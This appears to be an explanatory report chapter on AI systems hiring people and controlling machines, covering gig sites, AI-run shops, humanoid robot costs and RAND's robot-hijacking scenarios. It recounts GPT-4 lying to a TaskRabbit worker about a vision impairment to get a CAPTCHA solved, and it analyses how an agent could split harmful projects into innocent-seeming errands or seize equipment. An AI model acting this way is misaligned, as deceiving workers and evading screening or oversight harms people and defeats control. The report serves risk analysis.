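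The company's home page gives no figure for completed jobs. Of the 981 listings that YeckehZaare's searches returned in May, 531 had already been cancelled. The public data don't show who accepted a job, did it or got paid, so the cancellations don't prove that the work failed. Two rival sites were almost empty.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried working on RentAHuman soon after it opened and described the experience in an article that also ran as Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). He offered his time at $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and never heard back. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office for a start-up. When he hesitated,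 it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

The reporter finally accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The contact changed the meeting point while he was in the taxi, and when he arrived, somebody told him the flyers weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task had turned out to be advertising for AI companies. One reporter's experience is weak evidence about the average worker. But the failures were ordinary, such as an unanswered application and a changed meeting place, and a more capable agent wouldn't necessarily have prevented them.

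By October, some people were doing jobs and getting paid. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing from a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Weiler had actually hired them himself to test the site. Another listing paid €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did the task, though the listing gave no reason for it.

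Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. YeckehZaare's figures are consistent with this, since 676 of the 779 tasks were labeled as posted by a human and only 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Half of those 72 seem to have come from a single displayed name. Just under half of all the tasks required any action in the physical world, compared with 75% of those labeled as posted by an agent or bot. One would expect this difference if agents hire people mainly for things they can't do themselves, but YeckehZaare treats it as a hypothesis because so few requesters account for it.

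The company has meanwhile looked for steadier customers. *RentAHuman*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, lists a team of three and mentions collecting data for AI and robotics companies, for example by paying people to record household chores so that robots can learn from them. The profile claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or about four cents per user.

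### The study of 303 jobs

The most detailed study of who posts jobs on RentAHuman, and what they ask for, comes from the site's first weeks. Two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar, downloaded all 303 jobs that its public interface returned on 20 February 2026 and analysed them in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Together the jobs offered 12,049 places for workers, because a single post can ask for hundreds of people.

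The site gives every account an identifier, and its first few letters depend on how the account logs in. Mehta and Deshkumar used them to sort the jobs:

| How the job reached the site | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web page | 204 | 67.3% |
| Programming interface, with a key | 52 | 17.2% |
| MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools | 47 | 15.5% |

Software therefore posted 99 jobs, or 32.7%. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower limit, since a program can also post jobs through the ordinary web page. The figure is a weaker guide to how many jobs an AI decided to post, because a person can type a request and have a program send it.

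The job posts showed several further signs of automation. One account connected through MCP posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Many posts reused nearly the same title. A few told workers to send their results to an address that, on any computer, refers to that computer itself, so the results would have gone nowhere. A person would probably have noticed that mistake. But a short script working through a list could produce all of these signs without any AI model choosing the jobs.

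The site labeled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came from software, so workers couldn't use the label to tell which jobs those were. If the labels were still this unreliable in May, YeckehZaare's count of 72 agent listings could be far too low. The two studies measured different things three months apart, so the fall from a third to a tenth doesn't show that agents left. Some decline is plausible, though, because the share of jobs from software had already dropped to 24% after the launch week.

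Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 jobs separately and marked those that looked like a security risk. They agreed well (0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), settled their differences by discussion, and sorted the suspicious jobs into six classes:

| Class, in general terms | Jobs | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts for someone else to use | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
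| Checking places, facts or people | 12 | $10 |
| Paid follows and comments on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Sign-ups that earn someone a referral bonus | 5 | $4 |

Some of these jobs are clearly dishonest, but others seem suspicious only under a broad definition of risk. Seven of the twelve checking jobs came from a system that paid people to phone a public library and ask about its opening hours. An appendix also lists as suspicious an agent's request for someone to bring a cold drink to a man outside a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Krook quotes the original post, in which the agent explains that the man is its own user and would like a Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that the same kind of request could serve a worse purpose. That concern is fair, but including such requests makes 12 a poor count of actual abuse.

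The totals also don't match, since the six classes add up to 35 jobs but a later part of the paper, which tests seven simple rules for screening posts, counts 51 abusive ones. Those rules caught all 51 and wrongly flagged only one harmless job. However, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the jobs and tested them on the same jobs, which makes the result less impressive. A poster who knew the rules could also reword a request to avoid them. Still, if such simple rules would have caught the worst posts, the site was hardly screening at all. One job that asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up throughout.

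People abused gig work sites long before AI agents existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional freelance site, involved some kind of abuse. By that standard, abuse wasn't unusually common on RentAHuman in its first weeks.

The study can't show how much of this work anyone did. The posts attracted tens of thousands of applications, but according to one of the paper's tables, workers filled only 0.8% of the places. Of the 37 jobs the site marked as completed, 35 had no worker assigned. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers get what they want from applicants and then close the job without paying. One of the two had applied to follow an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot and never received an answer. That is only one case, and people who were just trying out a new website would also close their jobs without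 hiring anyone.

The sample covers two weeks, and 57% of the jobs date from the launch week, when curiosity and publicity peaked. It also leaves out hidden and deleted posts and all private messages. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that researchers would have to repeat the study on other sites and at other times before generalising from it.

### Shops with an AI manager

Running a shop is a harder test than an errand, because the manager has to keep paying people and deal with the consequences of earlier mistakes. In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in March 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office chat system. When it needed physical work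 done, it messaged Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also secretly posed as the wholesalers.

The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. But it turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and sold metal cubes at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Around 1 April it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

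In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking stock and costs, and a second AI agent acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Strict procedures, such as checking a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, helped more than the AI chief executive, which approved far more requests for leniency than it refused. Claudius still handled hiring badly. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

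The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried a version of the same machine, which did much worse. Reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

These trials show that an AI manager can keep a small business supplied with physical goods as long as somebody reliable carries them. The people who carried the goods had agreed in advance and wanted the experiment to work, which is very different from finding a stranger to put up flyers. Most of the money was lost through bad decisions about prices and requests, so the physical work wasn't the bottleneck.

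Andon Labs later tried this with employees. For *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, Pena (2026) visited a shop in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood where Luna, an AI manager built with Anthropic's technology, had hired people to look after the premises. Their jobs last longer than a brief one-off task, and they know that Luna is their manager. RentAHuman has a similar experiment, a laundromat with an AI manager, but its company profile includes no results.

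### What people arranged in the GPT-4 test

Workers don't always know that an AI has hired them. The best-known example dates from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. One task required getting past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the gig site TaskRabbit, who asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its working notes that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

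The researchers set GPT-4 the task, and one of them suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's browser actions by hand, though the story is often told as if GPT-4 had thought of everything and done it alone. They had also told the model to reason out loud, which is why its reasoning can be quoted. GPT-4 itself came up with the excuse it gave the worker. In the same round of tests, the model was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help.

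The test is long out of date as evidence of what agents can do, since they now post jobs and send messages through software made for the purpose. It is still a good example of how little persuasion people need to do a small favour, because the worker noticed something odd and asked the right question, but accepted the first plausible answer.

There is little evidence on whether AI systems can persuade people to do serious harm. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot praised the plan, and police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went. But Chail was mentally ill and raised the plan himself, so the case shows that a chatbot can strengthen an existing intention, not that it could recruit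 a stranger who has none.

### Helpers who don't know the purpose

An AI agent wouldn't have to persuade anyone to do harm if it split the job into errands that each looked harmless, so that no worker knew what they added up to. Criminals have long used people this way, and the law calls such a helper an innocent agent. In one old English case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, handed it to their child. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child and held the wife blameless.

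The rule depends on there being a guilty person behind the innocent one, and Krook is concerned with cases where there may be no such person. Suppose a user asks an agent to make money, and the agent hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The workers didn't know the scheme was illegal, the user didn't intend it, the developer didn't foresee it, and the law can't convict software. Krook proposes holding users and workers liable for well-known risks even without criminal intent, and developers liable for wider harm to the public. Workers who suspect wrongdoing and deliberately avoid asking about it may be guilty under existing law.

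Nobody in these sources has observed an agent splitting up a harmful project in this way, and Krook's scenarios are hypothetical. But the conditions for it exist. Workers on RentAHuman see only their own task, and the person in Porto walked in circles without learning why. A site that screens each post separately would also miss the larger project, which is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for filters that consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. Even those filters would fail if an agent spread the errands over several sites.

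### How far refusal and reporting protect

The usual reply is that people notice things, ask questions, turn jobs down, tell their friends and sometimes call the police. Lee argues against secret robot factories on this basis, saying that workers would figure out what they were making.

The reply is weak for petty wrongdoing. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, an offer to pay people to open accounts drew 87 applications, and a request for help with login codes drew 79. Another job, linked to one that involved impersonating somebody in interviews, required "discretion and confidentiality at all times" and drew 72. Some applicants may not have read the posts carefully, and an application isn't a finished job, but there was clearly no shortage of people willing to consider the work.

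It becomes stronger as a project grows. Suppose that each helper has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, and that they decide independently. (The figure is invented.) The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each helper:

| Helpers | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Splitting a job among more people makes each helper less likely to suspect something, but it also adds people who might. If ten people each have a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that nobody notices is about 90%. It is still about 90% if the agent divides the job among a hundred people who each have a 0.1% chance. Splitting helps only if each person's chance of noticing falls by a larger factor than the number of helpers rises. Somebody also has to put the pieces together, and that person sees more of the job than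 the others.

A worker's report helps only if someone acts on it. RentAHuman could review all of an account's posts after one worker complained, which would make a single report much more effective than the calculation suggests. In February, however, it apparently took no action even on blatant posts.

Identity checks could help more than vigilance because they don't depend on anyone guessing what a task is for. At the moment, they mostly apply to workers rather than customers. In nearly a third of the tasks in YeckehZaare's audit, workers were asked to prove who they were, but they had no reliable way to tell whether the customer was a person. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurate labels for jobs that come from software, limits on how fast an account can post, and human approval for risky requests. Tying each agent's account to a named person would also give the police a starting point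 for an investigation, although a determined criminal could use a stolen identity, as criminals do on other sites, or hire someone to open the account.

People will do short, cheap and sometimes baffling errands for an AI agent, at least when the errand is legal and somebody trustworthy has supplied the money. Larger projects need workers who come back, learn the job and adapt when plans change. Such projects have been tried only in a few small shops with friendly staff. It is harder to find out whether strangers would unknowingly carry out something dangerous, because a realistic test would mean deceiving them into it. For ethical reasons, Mehta and Deshkumar limited the task in their experiment to following one Instagram page.

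## Cost and likelihood compared with humanoid robots

A hired person can do almost any physical job, but may refuse it, misunderstand it or send an old photo as proof that it was done. Companies that make humanoid robots hope to offer the same range of work from a machine that an AI model controls directly. The value of this route depends on what the robots can do for their price and what else the same money would buy.

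### What humanoids do in late 2026

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Counts for the first half of the year vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from one research firm and over 22,000 from Counterpoint, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). These firms may be using different definitions of a humanoid, but they agree that shipments have multiplied within a year. Nearly all of the robots come from Chinese makers, according to TechNode's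 *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

Many of these robots work as attractions. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to parks, shops and other public places. Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou, paid $30,000 for his first humanoid and rents it out for 3,000 yuan ($443) a day to draw crowds at exhibitions or perform at events. In *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026), he calls today's robots "basically oversized toys" and says they can't operate on their own.

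Other humanoids are still in training. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a centre in southern China that has more than 100 of them. A dozen people in headsets guide some of the robots through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee, and the centre aims to sell the recordings to factories as training data. An experienced trainer gets about one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice might get one in 300. Three members of staff admitted that the centre depends on subsidies and has no clear way to become profitable. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told an industry panel in March that a lot of what people see is "dancing disguised as working".

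Some humanoids already move parts in factories. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot made by the Californian company Figure takes components out of containers, puts them in a trolley and pulls the trolley. The plant's head of logistics says the robots are still slower than people but improving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Mercedes is testing humanoids on similar jobs, and Hyundai plans to have them organise parts for its assembly workers.

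Homes are harder because every one is different. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, a strict and useful standard. If each attempt is independent, a robot that succeeds 56% of the time would complete three such jobs in a row only about 18% of the time (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56). Folding a single towel was still being reported as news that December, in *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026).

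Battery life is another limit. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) gives a running time of two to four hours, compared with industrial shifts of eight to twelve. A factory can recharge the robots or buy spares to cover the gaps, but either adds to the cost of the work.

Humanoid robot prices vary widely. The Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for its child-sized G1, according to Binder, who also mentions reports that Tesla wants to sell the full-size Optimus for $20,000. The company 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO at $20,000 in October 2025; at that time, Figure had not yet announced a price. Blake puts the manufacturing cost of an industrial-grade humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000.

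Sales figures give a rough check on these prices. The largest maker, AgiBot, took in nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That comes to about $31,000 per robot, though the average price was probably lower because some of the revenue may have come from other products and services.

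### Brooks on touch, and the makers' reply

Brooks doubts that a lower price would solve the main problem. He wrote in September 2025 that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, because their makers were trying to teach manual skill without a sense of touch.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, even though she can still see the matches and feel the forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and no robot hand has anything close to that.

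Brooks also points out that nobody has developed a way to record touch comparable to those for speech, images and text. Machine learning has worked extremely well on those three, and some engineers expect it to work equally well on hands, but it drew on decades or more of earlier work on recording and transmitting the signals. Telephone engineers, for example, worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs in order to understand it. A film of a hand shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or whether the object was slipping.

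Figure and Tesla are counting on human-shaped robots being able to learn enough from videos of people. Tesla has had workers fold T-shirts and pick things up while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras. The best evidence for this approach so far comes from Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes. The full version of its model completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour.

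These results show that the recordings help, but they don't test Brooks's claim very well, because folding laundry tolerates much more error than lighting a match. His colleague Benjie Holson had already explained that laundry is an easy case because the hands only need to open and close, a camera can show whether they are holding the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm.

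Garment factories may provide a better test. Separating two pieces of fabric requires the right amount of force, because too much distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, describes robots doing this job. If they can do it reliably at a normal working pace, that would be stronger evidence against Brooks's view than robots handling towels.

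### How many other machines there are

Humanoids are a tiny part of the machinery that software can command:

| Machines | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | Over 38,000 | Shipments, January to September 2026 |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | Shipments in 2025 |
| Drones | Over 2 million | Production in Ukraine alone in 2024, by its government's account |
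| Industrial robots | 5 million | In use in factories in 2025 |
| Connected devices | Around 20 billion | In use worldwide, a rough industry estimate |

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics) gives the industrial total and forecasts 655,000 new installations in 2026. If humanoid makers ship as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third, they will ship about 54,000 over the year, or one for every twelve new industrial robots. Of the professional service robots, 117,000 were for transport and logistics (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

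These numbers are a poor guide to how much the machines can physically do. Many of the 20 billion connected devices are sensors, speakers and cameras that move nothing, and others, such as light bulbs, can do very little. An industrial arm is strong but bolted to the floor, often behind a fence, and can only handle what comes within its reach. A drone can go almost anywhere but carries little and soon has to land. A humanoid could in principle do more kinds of work than any of them, which is why some security researchers worry about humanoids more than the number of humanoids seems to justify.

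### RAND's warning about a software update

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, warns that a software update could put millions of robots under hostile control. They include driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots as well as humanoids. An attacker who found a flaw common to many of these machines could send them all malicious instructions at once. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) ran the robots, each could carry out its orders intelligently without anyone steering it.

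The paper sorts the possible attackers by what they could do. One person might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone while staying out of sight. An organised group might run a campaign of such attacks. The worst cases involve a hostile state or an AGI that has escaped human control.

In the paper's main example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the motorways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. Vermeer and colleagues add that if robots had already taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services.

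Most of the machines in this example don't look human. The attack needs vehicles to carry loads and machines that can fly, and arms and legs contribute little. It also needs explosives, which somebody or something would have to obtain and load without attracting attention. Blocking the roads is the most believable part, because it only requires many driverless cars to stop in the wrong places.

Vermeer and colleagues argue that general-purpose robots carry a greater risk than specialised ones because they can do a wider range of things. A hijacked humanoid, for example, could do much more harm than a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner. That seems right for a future robot that can use tools and climb stairs. The argument is much weaker for the humanoids of 2026, which have trouble with varied packaging and need recharging after a few hours. Someone who hijacked a thousand of them might find that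 most were standing in shops and parks. They could still hurt people by falling on them or walking into them, because they weigh as much as a child or an adult.

However, an update could reach many humanoids quickly. AgiBot and Unitree account for about three-quarters of shipments, so a flaw in the update systems of these two companies would expose most new humanoids. Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* that the company wants one AI model to run many kinds of robot. A shared model would save robot makers a lot of work, but one successful attack on it might affect humanoids, wheeled machines and factory arms at the same time.

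Vermeer and colleagues suggest ways to make hijacking harder. Robots could accept updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station, and could have an emergency shutdown that sends them somewhere safe. Makers could give each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its job needs. A robot that can't run a large model on board would be less useful to an AI attacker, though a hijacker with a good internet connection might run the model elsewhere. They also propose banning armed, generally capable robots with AGI from all civilian uses, but acknowledge that most broader restrictions would have an economic cost. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

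Vermeer and colleagues warn about what could happen if two technologies mature together. They don't estimate how likely this outcome is, and they note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

### The cost of an hour's work

A robot's price matters less than the cost of the work it does. One way to calculate this is:

cost per useful hour = (purchase price ÷ working life in hours + hourly upkeep + hourly supervision) ÷ output relative to a person

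The robot's speed is easy to forget. A robot that costs $10 an hour to run but works at half a person's speed costs $20 for each hour of human work it replaces.

Binder uses a simpler calculation to argue that machine labour will be cheap. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works round the clock.

The sum is correct, but it assumes a robot that matches a person hour for hour and needs no repairs, charging or supervision. The second column below uses less generous figures, which are illustrative and don't come from any working robot:

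| | Binder's case | Illustrative case |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Output relative to a person | 100% | 50% |
| Value of an hour's work | $30 | $15 |
| Upkeep per hour | – | $5 |
| Supervision per hour | – | $3 |
| Saving per hour | $30 | $7 |
| Hours to pay back | 1,000 | About 4,300 |
| Time to pay back, round the clock | About six weeks | About six months |

Paying for itself in six months is still excellent for a machine. If the robot lasts 20,000 working hours, the purchase price adds only $1.50 to each hour. The cost formula gives (1.50 + 5 + 3) ÷ 0.5 = $19 per useful hour, well below $30. Binder's conclusion therefore holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about the robot, at least for the AGI he has in mind.

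It is more sensitive to other changes. If the robot charges for one hour after every three hours of work, the 4,300 hours take about eight months. If the factory runs only 40 hours a week, they take two years, and even Binder's 1,000 hours take 25 weeks.

Whether a robot pays for itself depends most on supervision. A supervision cost of $3 an hour means that one person paid $30 an hour looks after ten robots. If that person could manage only two, supervision would cost $15 an hour for each robot, which is the full value of its work, and the robot would never pay for itself. The Chinese training centre is far from one person per ten robots, since a dozen people there guide some of the robots one movement at a time. Waymo has reached a much better ratio with its taxis, after years of practice at one job.

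The AI also costs money to run. At the speed and cost per step that Leet and colleagues measured, the fastest configuration of GPT-6 Astra costs about $246 an hour for the controller alone, which is more than a robot arm could earn by stacking bowls. Slower or less capable set-ups were far cheaper, and a small model trained for one job should cost even less. Binder says future AI labour is hard to price, but he expects its cost to fall quickly because the cost of any fixed level of AI ability has fallen from year to year.

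### What the same money buys elsewhere

An ordinary industrial arm costs about as much as Binder's robot. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, the average is about $31,000 per robot. The buyer usually pays extra for the gripper, safety fencing and programming, which can easily cost more than the arm.

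| Option | Approximate price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | $13,500 | Small, with limited skills |
| Humanoid hired for events in Hangzhou | $443 a day | Can't work on its own |
| Average industrial arm | $31,000 | Stays in one place and needs programming |
| Small drone | A few hundred dollars | Carries little and flies briefly |
| Person hired to check something | $10 | Supplies the proof as well as the work |
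| Person hired for two hours in Budapest | $70 | Can refuse or fail to turn up |

Hiring a person is the cheapest option for almost any single job. The price of one $30,000 robot would buy 3,000 checks at $10 each, in 3,000 different towns, without shipping a robot to any of them. Renting the humanoid for an eight-hour day costs about $55 an hour, more than the person in the Budapest square earned. Customers evidently pay that for the novelty, since it makes little sense as a price for labour.

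The history of industrial arms suggests that purchase price alone is a poor basis for forecasts. For decades, factories have been able to buy strong, precise arms that can work through the night. Yet the world average is only 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and South Korea, the leader, has 1,066. If paying around $30,000 for an arm were enough to replace a worker, factories would surely have bought many more, so the main obstacle must be fitting the arm to the job.

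Binder thinks capable AI will remove the cost of programming each motion. Even if it does, the cheapest machine for many jobs may still be an arm on a stand. Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research centre at MIT, told the New York Times that humanoids can be "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler automation can do many repetitive tasks. General Motors is testing machines with arms and hands but no legs. Sterling Anderson, the company's head of product, thinks hands are useful in a factory but isn't convinced that legs are.

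A humanoid becomes a better buy when each job is too small to justify its own machine. Suppose a building has fifty different tasks, each taking ten minutes a day. Fifty special-purpose machines would stand idle almost all day, while one general-purpose robot could do all the tasks in a little over eight hours. But it would need to do all fifty well, and current robots have trouble with far fewer.

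### Equipment that is already in place

Equipment that someone else has already bought can be cheaper to use than any robot. Once an AI system has access to a pump or chiller, sending it another command costs almost nothing, because the owner pays for the electricity and repairs.

The expensive part may come before the first command. Engineers had a great deal to do before the software of Luo and colleagues could run a chiller plant, and the makers of Stuxnet spent years preparing to attack one uranium plant. The cost of each action is therefore:

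cost per action = preparation ÷ number of actions + running cost per action

Suppose preparation costs $200,000, an invented figure, and the software then sends a command every five minutes for three years. Preparation then adds about 63 cents to the cost of each of the 315,360 commands. If an attacker spends the same amount but can act only once before the owner regains control, preparation adds the full $200,000 to the cost of that action.

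AISI's tests on simulated office networks suggest that AI may reduce this cost considerably. The attacker would still need to know which command to send, especially to break a machine rather than stop it.

Much of this preparation is useful only at one site. A model of how one building responds to cold weather is of limited use in another with different chillers and pipes. A humanoid robot with a general ability to open valves could use it in other buildings too, which would be an advantage for somebody with many sites to visit. An AI system with a single target doesn't need a skill that transfers between sites, and a person with a key would usually do the job for less than a humanoid would cost.

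### How likely each route is

A cheap route can still be unlikely to work, so cost has to be weighed against the record of what has already happened:

| Route | Has it happened? | Has AI done it with little human help? | Largest or longest effect | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices and vehicles | Yes, daily | Yes, with occasional remote help | Over 4 million driverless taxi rides in California in three months | Approved areas and unfamiliar situations |
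| Industrial control with the owner's permission | Yes | Yes, after experts set it up | Control of a distillation column for almost a year before formal adoption | Safety limits, and software built for one job |
| Industrial control without permission | Yes | Only on test networks | Up to about 1,000 broken centrifuges; stoppages of a week or more | Manual controls, safety systems and, in Monterrey, a login |
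| Remotely operated machines | Yes | Partly; people prepared or supervised the work | 456 metres of driving on Mars | Delay, misjudged distances and lack of touch |
| Automated laboratories | Yes | Partly; staff supplied materials and fixed faults | Tests of more than 36,000 recipes in six months | Available equipment, stock and staff |
| Hired people | Yes | Partly; people usually supplied the money and accounts | Short errands, and small shops over several months | Missed meetings, weak proof and poor management |
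| Humanoid robots | Yes, mainly in shows and trials | Partly, in factory and home trials | Moving parts at a car factory | Slow work, unreliable hands and short battery life |

AI control has had its largest effects so far where owners chose to use it and kept paying for it. The most harmful effects came from people who broke into equipment, mostly before capable AI models existed. There is no well-documented case of an AI system seizing equipment without permission, running it with little human help and doing serious physical harm.

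Nobody has published sound probabilities for these routes, so the table can't reliably be turned into percentages. A researcher would need to know how many attacks were attempted to work out how often they succeed, and neither attackers nor victims like to publish failures. The record also describes past models, so a success rate from early 2026 may already be too low for the models released by November. The number of connected machines is changing too.

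The chance that a route leads to harm depends both on its success rate and on whether some person or AI system wants to use it that way. Millions of safe robotaxi rides, for example, are good evidence of how well the software drives, but not of how often someone will try to hijack it. Any ranking is therefore a judgment about which route would be easiest to use for a person or AI system that intended to use it.

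### One effect compared with years of varied work

For a single physical effect, an AI system's best option is equipment it can already access. The machine is in place, sending a command costs almost nothing, and software has controlled such equipment for decades. Hiring a person is nearly as good an option and works for many more kinds of job, provided the request sounds reasonable. Breaking into equipment is less certain to work, but exposed controllers and weak passwords make it a realistic way to stop a pump or open a valve. Ordering work from a laboratory is effective for the few tasks that suit the laboratory's machines.

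Humanoids come last on this list. There are few of them, most are far from anything important, and an attacker who controlled one would still have to get it through a locked door. A person could do almost any one-off task that a humanoid could do in 2026, sooner and for the price of a meal.

The order changes when the work must last for years and vary from day to day. People move to the top because they can learn a new job, notice when something looks wrong and repair their own tools. However, they also become more expensive, since a worker paid $30 an hour for a 40-hour week costs about $60,000 a year, and over a long project more of them have time to work out what it is for.

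Special-purpose machines come next. Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and chiller controls can each do one kind of work for years, but a project with a hundred kinds of work would need many different machines and somebody to repair them. Seized equipment drops to near the bottom because owners usually notice when it stops doing what they want. In the cases so far, they have taken back control or shut it down, even when finding the intruder took months.

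Humanoids gain the most from the change, because their purchase price is spread over thousands of hours of work and the variety of tasks they can do starts to be worth paying for. In the illustrative case above, a robot with half a person's output still costs much less per useful hour than a person. No such robot exists yet for varied work, and once one does, a wheeled machine with two arms may do most of the same jobs for less. The humanoid's remaining advantage would be in places with stairs, ladders and narrow doors that nobody wants to rebuild, such as an old waterworks.

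## Scenarios and models of AI that no longer depends on people

An AI system that runs machines or hires people for years still depends on whoever maintains its computers. This hardly matters for a single physical effect, such as opening a valve, because the computers only have to run until the valve opens. It matters much more if the goal is to hold power permanently. A demanding test of independence, suggested by Cotra (2026) in *Self-sufficient AI*, is whether AI systems could survive, reproduce and keep growing indefinitely without humans.

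No AI system is close to passing this test, and forecasts of when one will vary widely. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who argued in 2023 that a rogue AI would lack manpower and infrastructure. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never exist.

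### What keeps AI running

A data centre needs electricity and cooling around the clock. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), cooling takes millions of gallons of water a day, and the power plants that supply data centres consume far more water than the centres themselves. Software already adjusts some of the equipment involved, as it does at Google, but it can't weld a pipe or carry a new pump into the building. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists electricians, pipefitters, air-conditioning technicians, welders and labourers among the workers needed to open any data centre. Industry leaders increasingly think a shortage of these workers limits construction as much as shortages of chips and power do.

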